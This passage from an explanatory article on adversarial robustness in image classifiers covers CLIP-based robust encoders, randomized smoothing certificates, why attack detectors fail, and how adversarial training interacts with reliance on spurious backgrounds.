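ObjectNet is the fairer comparison because TeCoA and FARE were trained on ImageNet. On ObjectNet, TeCoA and FARE lost much of CLIP's accuracy on unattacked images, while ΔCLIP kept most of it. ΔCLIP is also a larger model with different training data, so starting adversarial training early may not explain the whole difference.

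How much ordinary accuracy ΔCLIP loses depends on the test. The researchers describe the loss as little or none, but on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that earlier classifiers were especially likely to get wrong, ΔCLIP scored 46.1% and OpenAI's CLIP scored 77.5%.

They then trained LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, on pictures altered to make it produce the wrong words. This training failed completely with an ordinary CLIP encoder, but with ΔCLIP it made LLaVA more robust than ΔCLIP did alone. Attacks on the resulting model sometimes produced alterations that looked like writing in the picture. An attacker apparently had to add something with a visible meaning to change the model's answer.

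Methods that need fewer resources have continued to appear. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) adapts a CLIP model using only 16 training images per class and reports a robust accuracy of 68.9% on pet photographs with perturbations of up to 4/255. But its test, like the one in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, used only the two PGD-based parts of AutoAttack. Without Square Attack, such tests are less likely to detect hidden gradients, so their scores are not directly comparable with those on RobustBench.

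### Changes outside the training budget

A real attacker may use a different kind of change, or a larger budget, than the network faced in adversarial training. Wang, Xie and colleagues' comparison includes versions of TeCoA and FARE trained at 2/255, half the budget of the versions in the table. When attacked at 4/255 on ImageNet, these scored 35.7% and 17.4%, compared with 42.5% and 35.4% for the versions trained at 4/255. Some protection extends beyond the training budget, but how much depends on the method. Training at the smaller budget also reduced ordinary accuracy less.

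Protection can also extend to other norms. The ImageNet network with the record score trained only against L-infinity changes, but Wang, Li and colleagues also tested it with an L2 budget of 2 and an L1 budget of 75. The L2 budget lets an attacker change four pixel values from black to white, which is far more than four brightness steps each. The L1 budget allows the same change to 75 values. The network scored 70.4% against L2 attacks and 46.7% against L1 attacks, about 14 and 13 points above the previous best for networks trained only against L-infinity changes. Its L1 score is still 24 points below its score against L-infinity attacks.

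Robustness to visible changes can transfer more narrowly. For example, the network that Zimmerli and colleagues trained on geometric patterns handled new shapes but not new colours. Robust accuracy measured under one norm is therefore poor evidence of how a classifier will respond to alterations that the norm doesn't describe.

### Randomized smoothing

Attack-based tests cannot prove that a classifier is safe, but some methods provide a proof. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) developed the best-known such method for large networks in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Their method adds different random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the network trains on noisy images so that it can still recognise the objects.

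A small change to the image cannot alter the vote very much, because the noisy copies of the original and those of the altered image are largely the same kind of picture. If the winning class gets a share *p*<sub>A</sub> of the votes and the next class a share *p*<sub>B</sub>, no change with an L2 size below *R* can alter the result, where

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

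Here Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Shares of 0.99 and 0.01 become 2.33 and −2.33, so with noise of 0.5 the certified radius is 0.25 × 4.65 = 1.16. In the worst case, a change of size 0.5 would lower the winner's share from 99% to about 91%, and one of size 1.16 would lower it to 50%.

The true shares are unknown, so the method estimates them from a sample of noisy copies. If the network gives the same answer for all 1,000 copies, one can be 99.9% confident that this answer's true share is at least 99.3%, which certifies a radius of 1.23. If it gives the same answer for 100,000 copies, the radius rises to 1.91, but the network has to classify 100,000 images to produce one certified answer. More noise also increases the radius for the same split of answers, but it makes the objects harder to recognise.

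Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images as correctly classified at an L2 radius of 0.5, using a method that adds random noise to each image before classifying it. In 2022, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised this to 71% by using an image generator to remove the noise before classification.

The certificate guarantees only that the answer will stay the same, so a wrong answer can be certified too. It applies to the vote over noisy copies, not to the underlying network, and there is a small chance that it is wrong because the vote is estimated from a random sample. It does not cover rotations or other changes whose L2 size exceeds the radius.

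A radius of 1.16 is small compared with the changes allowed in L-infinity attacks. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image, it allows each value to change by only about three-quarters of a brightness step. Changing every value by four steps, as in the ImageNet tests above, produces a change with an L2 size of 6.1, which the certificate does not cover.

### Detecting attacked images

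A developer could also leave the classifier unchanged and try to detect and reject attacked images. Some detectors are networks trained to tell attacked images from ordinary ones, while others check for unusual statistics in the pixels or in the classifier's internal features.

Detectors often work well against attackers who don't know about them. For example, *Beyond Accuracy* mentions criticism that AutoAttack's alterations are easy to detect, but AutoAttack is designed only to change the classification. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked ten published detectors with alterations designed to fool both the classifier and the detector. They added a term to the attacker's loss that rewards alterations the detector accepts, and they bypassed all ten detectors.

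Tramèr (2022) gave a theoretical reason for such failures in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. Suppose a classifier and detector together are reliable for changes up to ε, so that they accept the original image with its correct label and reject any altered version that the classifier gets wrong. They could then be turned into a robust classifier for changes up to ε/2:

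1. Take the image to classify, which an attacker may have changed by up to ε/2.
2. Search all images within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts.
3. Return the classifier's label for that image.

The search must succeed because the original image lies within ε/2. Any other accepted image it finds is at most ε from the original, so its label must also be correct.

The search would take far too long to be practical, but the argument can be used to check claims about detectors. For example, a detector that reliably caught changes of up to 16/255 on CIFAR-10 would imply that a classifier with nearly perfect robust accuracy at 8/255 is possible, while the best known score is 75.3%. Tramèr found that most of the published detectors he examined implied robustness far beyond that of the best classifiers of the time. Their developers were more likely to have tested them with weak attacks than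 to have unknowingly solved the harder problem.

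## Does protection against one failure help against the other?

Adversarial training often makes a classifier rely more on the background. Moayeri and colleagues showed this in 2022, first in a linear model and then in networks trained on ImageNet. Other researchers have tested whether a classifier that relies less on the background also withstands attacks better. They found some gains, but their tests used a weak attack or an attacker who could not change the background.

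### Why an attacker makes a spurious feature worth using

Moayeri and colleagues' model predicts a number *y* by multiplying each feature in *x* by a weight and adding up the results. The weights together are θ, and the loss is the squared error. An attacker who changes the features by δ moves the prediction by θ·δ, and can always choose the direction that adds to the existing error. The worst loss on one example is therefore

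$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \big(y - \theta\cdot(x+\delta)\big)^2 = \big(|y - \theta\cdot x| + \varepsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\big)^2, \qquad \frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{q}=1$$

The formula takes the size of the ordinary error, adds the budget times the size of the weights, and squares the total. The size of the weights is their dual norm, which depends on the attacker's norm.

Suppose that *y* equals a core feature with a standard deviation of 1, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. In the training data, a spurious feature is an exact copy of the core one. A model that puts a weight of 1 on the core feature makes the same predictions as a model that puts 0.5 on each, but the attacker can move them by different amounts:

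| Attacker's norm | How to measure the weights | Core feature only | Weight split equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Largest weight | 1 | 0.5 |
| L2 | Square root of the sum of squares | 1 | 0.71 |
| L-infinity | Sum of the weights, ignoring signs | 1 | 1 |

Under L2, an attacker facing the split model has to divide the budget between two features. Under L1, the attacker can use the whole budget on one feature, but that feature has only half the weight. Under L-infinity, the attacker can change both features by the full amount, so splitting the weight adds no protection.

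If the errors follow a bell curve with variance σ², the average attacked loss is

$$\sigma^2 + 2\sqrt{2/\pi}\;\sigma\,\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q + \varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_q^2$$

With an L2 budget of 0.5, the adversarial loss is 0.01 + 0.080 + 0.25 = 0.340 for the core-only model and 0.01 + 0.056 + 0.125 = 0.191 for the split model, so adversarial training would favour the split model.

Now suppose the copy becomes independent of the core feature in a new setting. The core-only model's ordinary squared error is still 0.01, but the split model's rises to 0.51. The split model also loses its advantage under attack, where its squared error is 1.04 compared with 0.340 for the core-only model, because its resistance depended on the correlation.

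An exact copy does no harm on the training data, so standard training could also end up with the equal split. The difference between the two kinds of training is clearer with an imperfect copy. If the spurious feature has a 0.95 correlation with the core feature, splitting the weight raises the ordinary error from 0.01 to 0.035, so standard training would put all the weight on the core feature. But splitting still lowers the attacked loss from 0.340 to 0.266, so adversarial training would split the weight despite the larger ordinary error.

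The L-infinity result changes if the spurious feature has a larger scale. If the copy is three times as large as the core feature, a weight of one third on the copy alone gives the same predictions as the core-only model. An attack with an L-infinity budget of 0.5 then produces a loss of 0.064, compared with 0.340 for the core-only model. If the copy later becomes independent of the core feature, the copy-only model has an ordinary error of 2.01. Backgrounds can have a large scale in this sense, since an attacker with a budget of eight brightness steps can do little to make grass look like water.

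Moayeri and colleagues also calculated the best weights for a model with two core features and three spurious ones. As the L1 or L2 attack budget grew, a larger share of the weight went to the spurious features. They explain this as a game between the model and the attacker. If the model uses only the core features, the attacker directs the whole budget at those, which makes the untouched spurious features relatively more useful. At equilibrium, the model uses both kinds. In further tests with L1 attacks, the spurious features' share of the squared weights levelled off at their share of all features, as if the model treated both kinds alike. With L-infinity attacks, the model relied on spurious features only when the researchers scaled those features up.

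*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) uses the same formula to compare adversarial training with two older statistical methods. Training against L2 attacks resembles ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the weights and tends to spread weight over correlated features. Training against L-infinity attacks resembles the lasso, which penalises their absolute values and tends to set many to zero. On data from 442 diabetes patients, L-infinity training and the lasso gave almost the same weights over a range of settings. This supports the distinction between the norms, at least for linear models.

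The theory has limits that matter for photographs. It treats core and spurious features as separate inputs, but an object's colour, for example, can be spurious and still be part of the object. It also describes the best weights given unlimited data, so it leaves out overfitting.

### Twenty adversarially trained ImageNet networks

To test the theory on images, Moayeri and colleagues took 20 public networks, ten ResNet18s and ten ResNet50s, that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet. Five networks of each design had been trained against L2 attacks, with budgets from 0.25 to 5, and five against L-infinity attacks, with budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255. An attacker who spreads an L2 budget of 5 evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image can change each value by about three brightness steps.

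Nine of the ten L2 networks and five of the ten L-infinity networks had a larger background gap than the standard network of the same design. The gap was 18.9% of accuracy on same-class backgrounds for the ResNet50 with the largest L2 budget, compared with 9.7% for the standard ResNet50.

For Waterbirds, the researchers kept each network's internal features fixed and trained only a new last layer on the biased training images. They then measured the gap in accuracy between aligned and conflicting images. This gap was larger in all ten L2 networks and six of the ten L-infinity networks than in the standard network. In both tests, the gaps grew almost steadily with the training budget, as the theory predicts for L2 attacks.

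These networks were also less accurate on ordinary photographs. The ResNet50 with the largest L2 budget scored 56.1% on ImageNet, against 75.8% for the standard ResNet50. A less accurate network has less accuracy to lose, so its absolute gap may understate its reliance on the background. But Xiao and colleagues had found that less accurate networks tend to have larger background gaps, so the lower accuracy could account for part of the increase.

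Comparing ObjectNet with ImageNet-C partly addresses this problem. ObjectNet shows household objects in unusual places and positions, which breaks the usual link between object and setting. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur and similar damage to ImageNet photographs, affecting object and background alike. Moayeri and colleagues divided each network's accuracy on each test by its accuracy on ImageNet. The ratio for ImageNet-C was roughly the same for standard and adversarially trained networks, but the ratio for ObjectNet was lower for adversarially trained ones.

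The control isn't perfect, because ObjectNet also changes the viewpoint and the object's rotation, and a weak network may lose a larger share of its accuracy on a hard test, whatever cues it uses. ΔCLIP shows a similar pattern. It was 1.8 points less accurate than OpenAI's CLIP on ImageNet but 8.4 points less accurate on ObjectNet. This is only weak support, because the two encoders also differ in other ways.

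Moayeri and colleagues also added noise to either the object or its surroundings and compared the loss of accuracy. On RIVAL10, a dataset with ten broad classes, adversarially trained networks were less sensitive than standard networks to the object relative to the background. On a version of ImageNet with all 1,000 classes, this held for L2 training but not for L-infinity training. They suggest that with 1,000 classes, a smaller change is enough to make one class's background look like another's, so the spurious features have a smaller scale, but they did not measure the scale directly.

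The L2 results also held for other network designs. In a wider ResNet50 trained with an L2 budget of 5, the background gap was 50% larger than in its standard counterpart, and five other designs trained with an L2 budget of 3 gave similar results. But some L-infinity networks relied on backgrounds less than standard ones did. The theory explains why L-infinity networks might ignore a spurious feature, though Moayeri and colleagues say it does not explain why they would rely on one less than standard networks do.

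The increases could also have an explanation that does not involve dividing an attacker's budget. Adversarial training discourages the use of fine detail, which often helps to identify an animal. As in the cow and camel example, the background becomes more useful when a classifier recognises shape less accurately. A network that has become worse at recognising birds could therefore rely more on water and land. The Waterbirds result fits both explanations.

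The effect is also modest compared with that of the training data. Xiao and colleagues more than doubled a standard ResNet50's background gap just by changing its training images. *Corner Cases* (2025), a paper on the size and position of objects in ImageNet photographs, cites later work by Moayeri and others, which found that reliance on spurious features depends more on a model's training data than on how it is trained.

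### A spurious feature that raises robust accuracy

In a test with coloured images, Moayeri and colleagues found that adding a spurious correlation to the training data made classifiers harder to attack. If adversarial vulnerability came from spurious correlations in general, the classifiers should have become easier to attack. The researchers added 0.25, or about 64 brightness steps, to every value in the red or green channel of each CIFAR-10 image. They made most images from the first five classes redder and most from the other five greener, and gave the remaining images the other colour. They then trained ResNet18s in the standard way on versions of the data that differed in how many images had their class's usual colour.

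On test images with the same link between colour and class, a stronger link gave higher accuracy. The gain was larger under attack, where the difference in accuracy between the strongest and weakest links was up to four times as large as on ordinary images. This is probably because an attacker limited to small changes cannot undo a shift of 64 brightness steps. The colour therefore still helps the network tell a cat from a dog, for instance, because the two belong to different halves of the classes.

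The same thing happened when the researchers changed the images' brightness instead of their colour. They also tested real backgrounds. They further trained the adversarially trained networks on ImageNet-9 objects with backgrounds from either the same class or a random class, then tested each network on the kind of images it had trained on. Same-class backgrounds, which help predict the label, raised both ordinary and robust accuracy, and nearly always raised robust accuracy more.

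These results contradict the claim that spurious features always cause adversarial vulnerability, though some still might. Moayeri and colleagues note that the fragile cues in the causal accounts may differ from the ones they studied. The benefit also lasts only as long as the correlation does, so robust accuracy measured on images from the usual source can include protection that would disappear in a new setting.

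### When training against attacks reduces the bias

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) offer a possible reason why reliance on the background fell in some cases. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, they study linear classifiers on data with two classes, a core feature that always agrees with the label, and a spurious feature that agrees with it a set share of the time. They also vary each feature's separability, which is the distance between its two clusters of values relative to their spread.

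Adversarial training is hard to analyse because the attack changes whenever the classifier does. Wang and colleagues therefore replace it with two stages:

1. Train a classifier on ordinary data and use it to attack each training example once.
2. Train a second classifier on the attacked examples and test it on unaltered data in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label.

Comparing the two classifiers shows whether the attacked examples increased or reduced dependence on the spurious feature. For L2 attacks, the results mostly agreed with Moayeri and colleagues' trade-off. For L-infinity attacks, the second classifier did better than the first over a wide range of separabilities when the training data were moderately biased. When the bias was severe, it did better only if the core feature was more separable than the spurious one.

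A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the core feature averages 2 for one class and −2 for the other, and the spurious feature clusters at 3 and −3. An L-infinity attack moves both features by 0.1 towards the wrong class.

| Share of examples where the spurious feature matches | Its average for the first class | Lost to the attack | Lost from the core feature |
|---|---|---|---|
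| 60% | 0.6 | 17% | 5% |
| 95% | 2.7 | 4% | 5% |

With a match of 60%, the conflicting examples pull the spurious feature's average close to zero, so the same shift removes a larger share of its contribution. With a match of 95%, the core feature loses a slightly larger share than the spurious one. Even at 95%, if the core feature's clusters were at 3 and −3 and the spurious feature's at 2 and −2, the attack would remove 3% of the core feature's contribution and 6% of the spurious feature's, making the spurious feature less useful to the classifier.

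Experiments with linear classifiers on artificial data matched the theory, including when Wang and colleagues ran ordinary adversarial training with a new attack at each step. But the theoretical results use a budget of 0.01, while the cluster centres are between 1 and 6 apart, so they are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size. Wang and colleagues did not test photographs, because separability is hard to measure or control in real images. Their theory may explain why some L-infinity networks relied less on backgrounds, but nobody has yet shown that those networks met its conditions.

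### Does reducing bias change robust accuracy?

*Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations* (2021) tested this in networks that learn from unlabelled images. Such networks are trained to produce similar internal features for altered versions of the same photograph. The experiment removed or replaced backgrounds during this training so that the networks could no longer use them to match the versions. In one variant, the network also had to tell apart different objects on the same background.

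The table compares three such training methods before and after the change that most reduced the background gap. The attack is the one-step fast gradient sign method.

| Training method | Background gap, before | Background gap, after | Accuracy under attack, before | Accuracy under attack, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v2 | 10.0 points | 4.4 points | 7.8% | 13.1% |
| BYOL | 9.1 points | 4.4 points | 10.4% | 13.4% |
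| SwAV | 11.4 points | 9.0 points | 9.1% | 10.4% |

The method that reduced the gap most also gained the most accuracy under attack, and the one that reduced it least gained the least. The networks also became about one point more accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs, so general improvement may explain part of the effect. Their accuracy under attack was still very low, even though the attack was weak. A stronger attack such as PGD would probably have removed most of the remaining accuracy, as it does for other networks without adversarial training.

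In *Can Attention Masks Improve Adversarial Robustness?*, Vaishnavi, Cong and colleagues (2019) blacked out everything except the object in each image and trained networks on the result. They used small pictures of ten kinds of everyday objects and animals from MS-COCO, a collection in which people had outlined the objects, and photographs of German traffic signs. The attack was PGD with ten steps and an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

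| Training | Background | MS-COCO, ordinary | MS-COCO, attacked | Traffic signs, ordinary | Traffic signs, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Kept | 79.5% | 2.3% | 98.0% | 18.7% |
| Standard | Removed | 81.6% | 3.0% | 98.0% | 38.4% |
| Adversarial | Kept | 61.5% | 30.8% | 89.5% | 55.3% |
| Adversarial | Removed | 72.9% | 53.6% | 91.2% | 64.6% |

On MS-COCO, removing the background hardly helped the standard network against attacks, which suggests that most of the network's weakness lay in how it responded to the object. Removing the background raised the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy by almost 23 points and its ordinary accuracy by 11.

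However, the attacker in these tests could change only the pixels left after the background was removed. These made up about 56% of an MS-COCO picture and about 25% of a traffic sign picture, so some of the gain must come from having fewer pixels to attack. The black surroundings also preserve the object's outline, which the attacker cannot change and which may be enough to identify a cow or an umbrella. Vaishnavi and colleagues call their results an upper limit because they assumed that a system could always find the object correctly. A real attacker could also try to mislead the program that removes the background.

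This is consistent with the finding that informative backgrounds raise robust accuracy. Moayeri and colleagues compared two kinds of background that the attacker could alter, while Vaishnavi and colleagues removed the background, so the network could not use it and the attacker could not alter it.

Neither experiment tested the methods that use groups, such as group DRO or retraining the last layer. Last-layer retraining doesn't change any fragile features the earlier layers have learned, so there is little reason to expect much protection from it alone.

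According to the full title of *Like Oil and Water* (2025), group-robustness methods may also be at odds with defences against poisoning, a different kind of attack in which someone tampers with the training data. This could happen with Just Train Twice, which repeats the training images that a first network gets wrong. Those include images of rare groups, but they could also include poisoned images with wrong labels.

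### Methods that aim at both

"Adversarial training" can be misleading here because it also refers to a method of removing bias. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes this method as training a network's internal features so that one classifier can predict the correct label from them but another cannot predict the spurious feature. In one medical application, the second classifier is trained to identify the hospital. The features are trained against this second classifier rather than on altered images, so success does not imply resistance to adversarial examples.

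Other methods use adversarial attacks to reduce bias. *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) derives a formal link between adversarial training and invariant risk minimisation. Domain-wise Adversarial Training, the method based on this link, applies adversarial training to data divided by source to improve accuracy on images from new sources.

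*Towards Accuracy-Fairness Paradox* (2020) uses adversarial examples as extra training images for rare groups. If a classifier for arched eyebrows has too few training pictures of men with them, the method alters pictures of women until a gender classifier labels them as male. This relies on the finding by Ilyas and colleagues that adversarial perturbations contain real information about the class they imitate. A network trained only on the altered images was 55.6% accurate on real pictures when the images were made with an ordinary gender classifier, and 89.1% accurate when they were made with a more robust one. Adversarial robustness therefore helped reduce bias, but it was the robustness of the network used to make the extra images.

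Chen, Dong and Xie (2023), in *Releasing Inequality Phenomena in L∞-Adversarial Training via Input Gradient Distillation*, try to correct a weakness that adversarial training creates. Networks trained against L-infinity attacks can depend heavily on a few pixels, and they fail when something covers those pixels or adds random noise to them. The paper's method makes the influence of different pixels more even. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, it reduced the error rate by up to 60% under noise and by up to 16.5% when the pixels were covered, while preserving adversarial robustness. These tests don't measure reliance on misleading backgrounds, so a network could improve on them and still misclassify a cow on a beach.

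A simpler combination would use existing methods. In their Waterbirds test, Moayeri and colleagues trained a new last layer on biased images and left the rest of each adversarially trained network unchanged. A developer could instead train that layer on balanced groups, as Kirichenko and colleagues did with standard networks. The result would depend on whether the adversarially trained features still contain enough detail to recognise the birds. The developer would also have to test the finished classifier against attacks again, because a new last layer can give more weight to features that are easier to alter.
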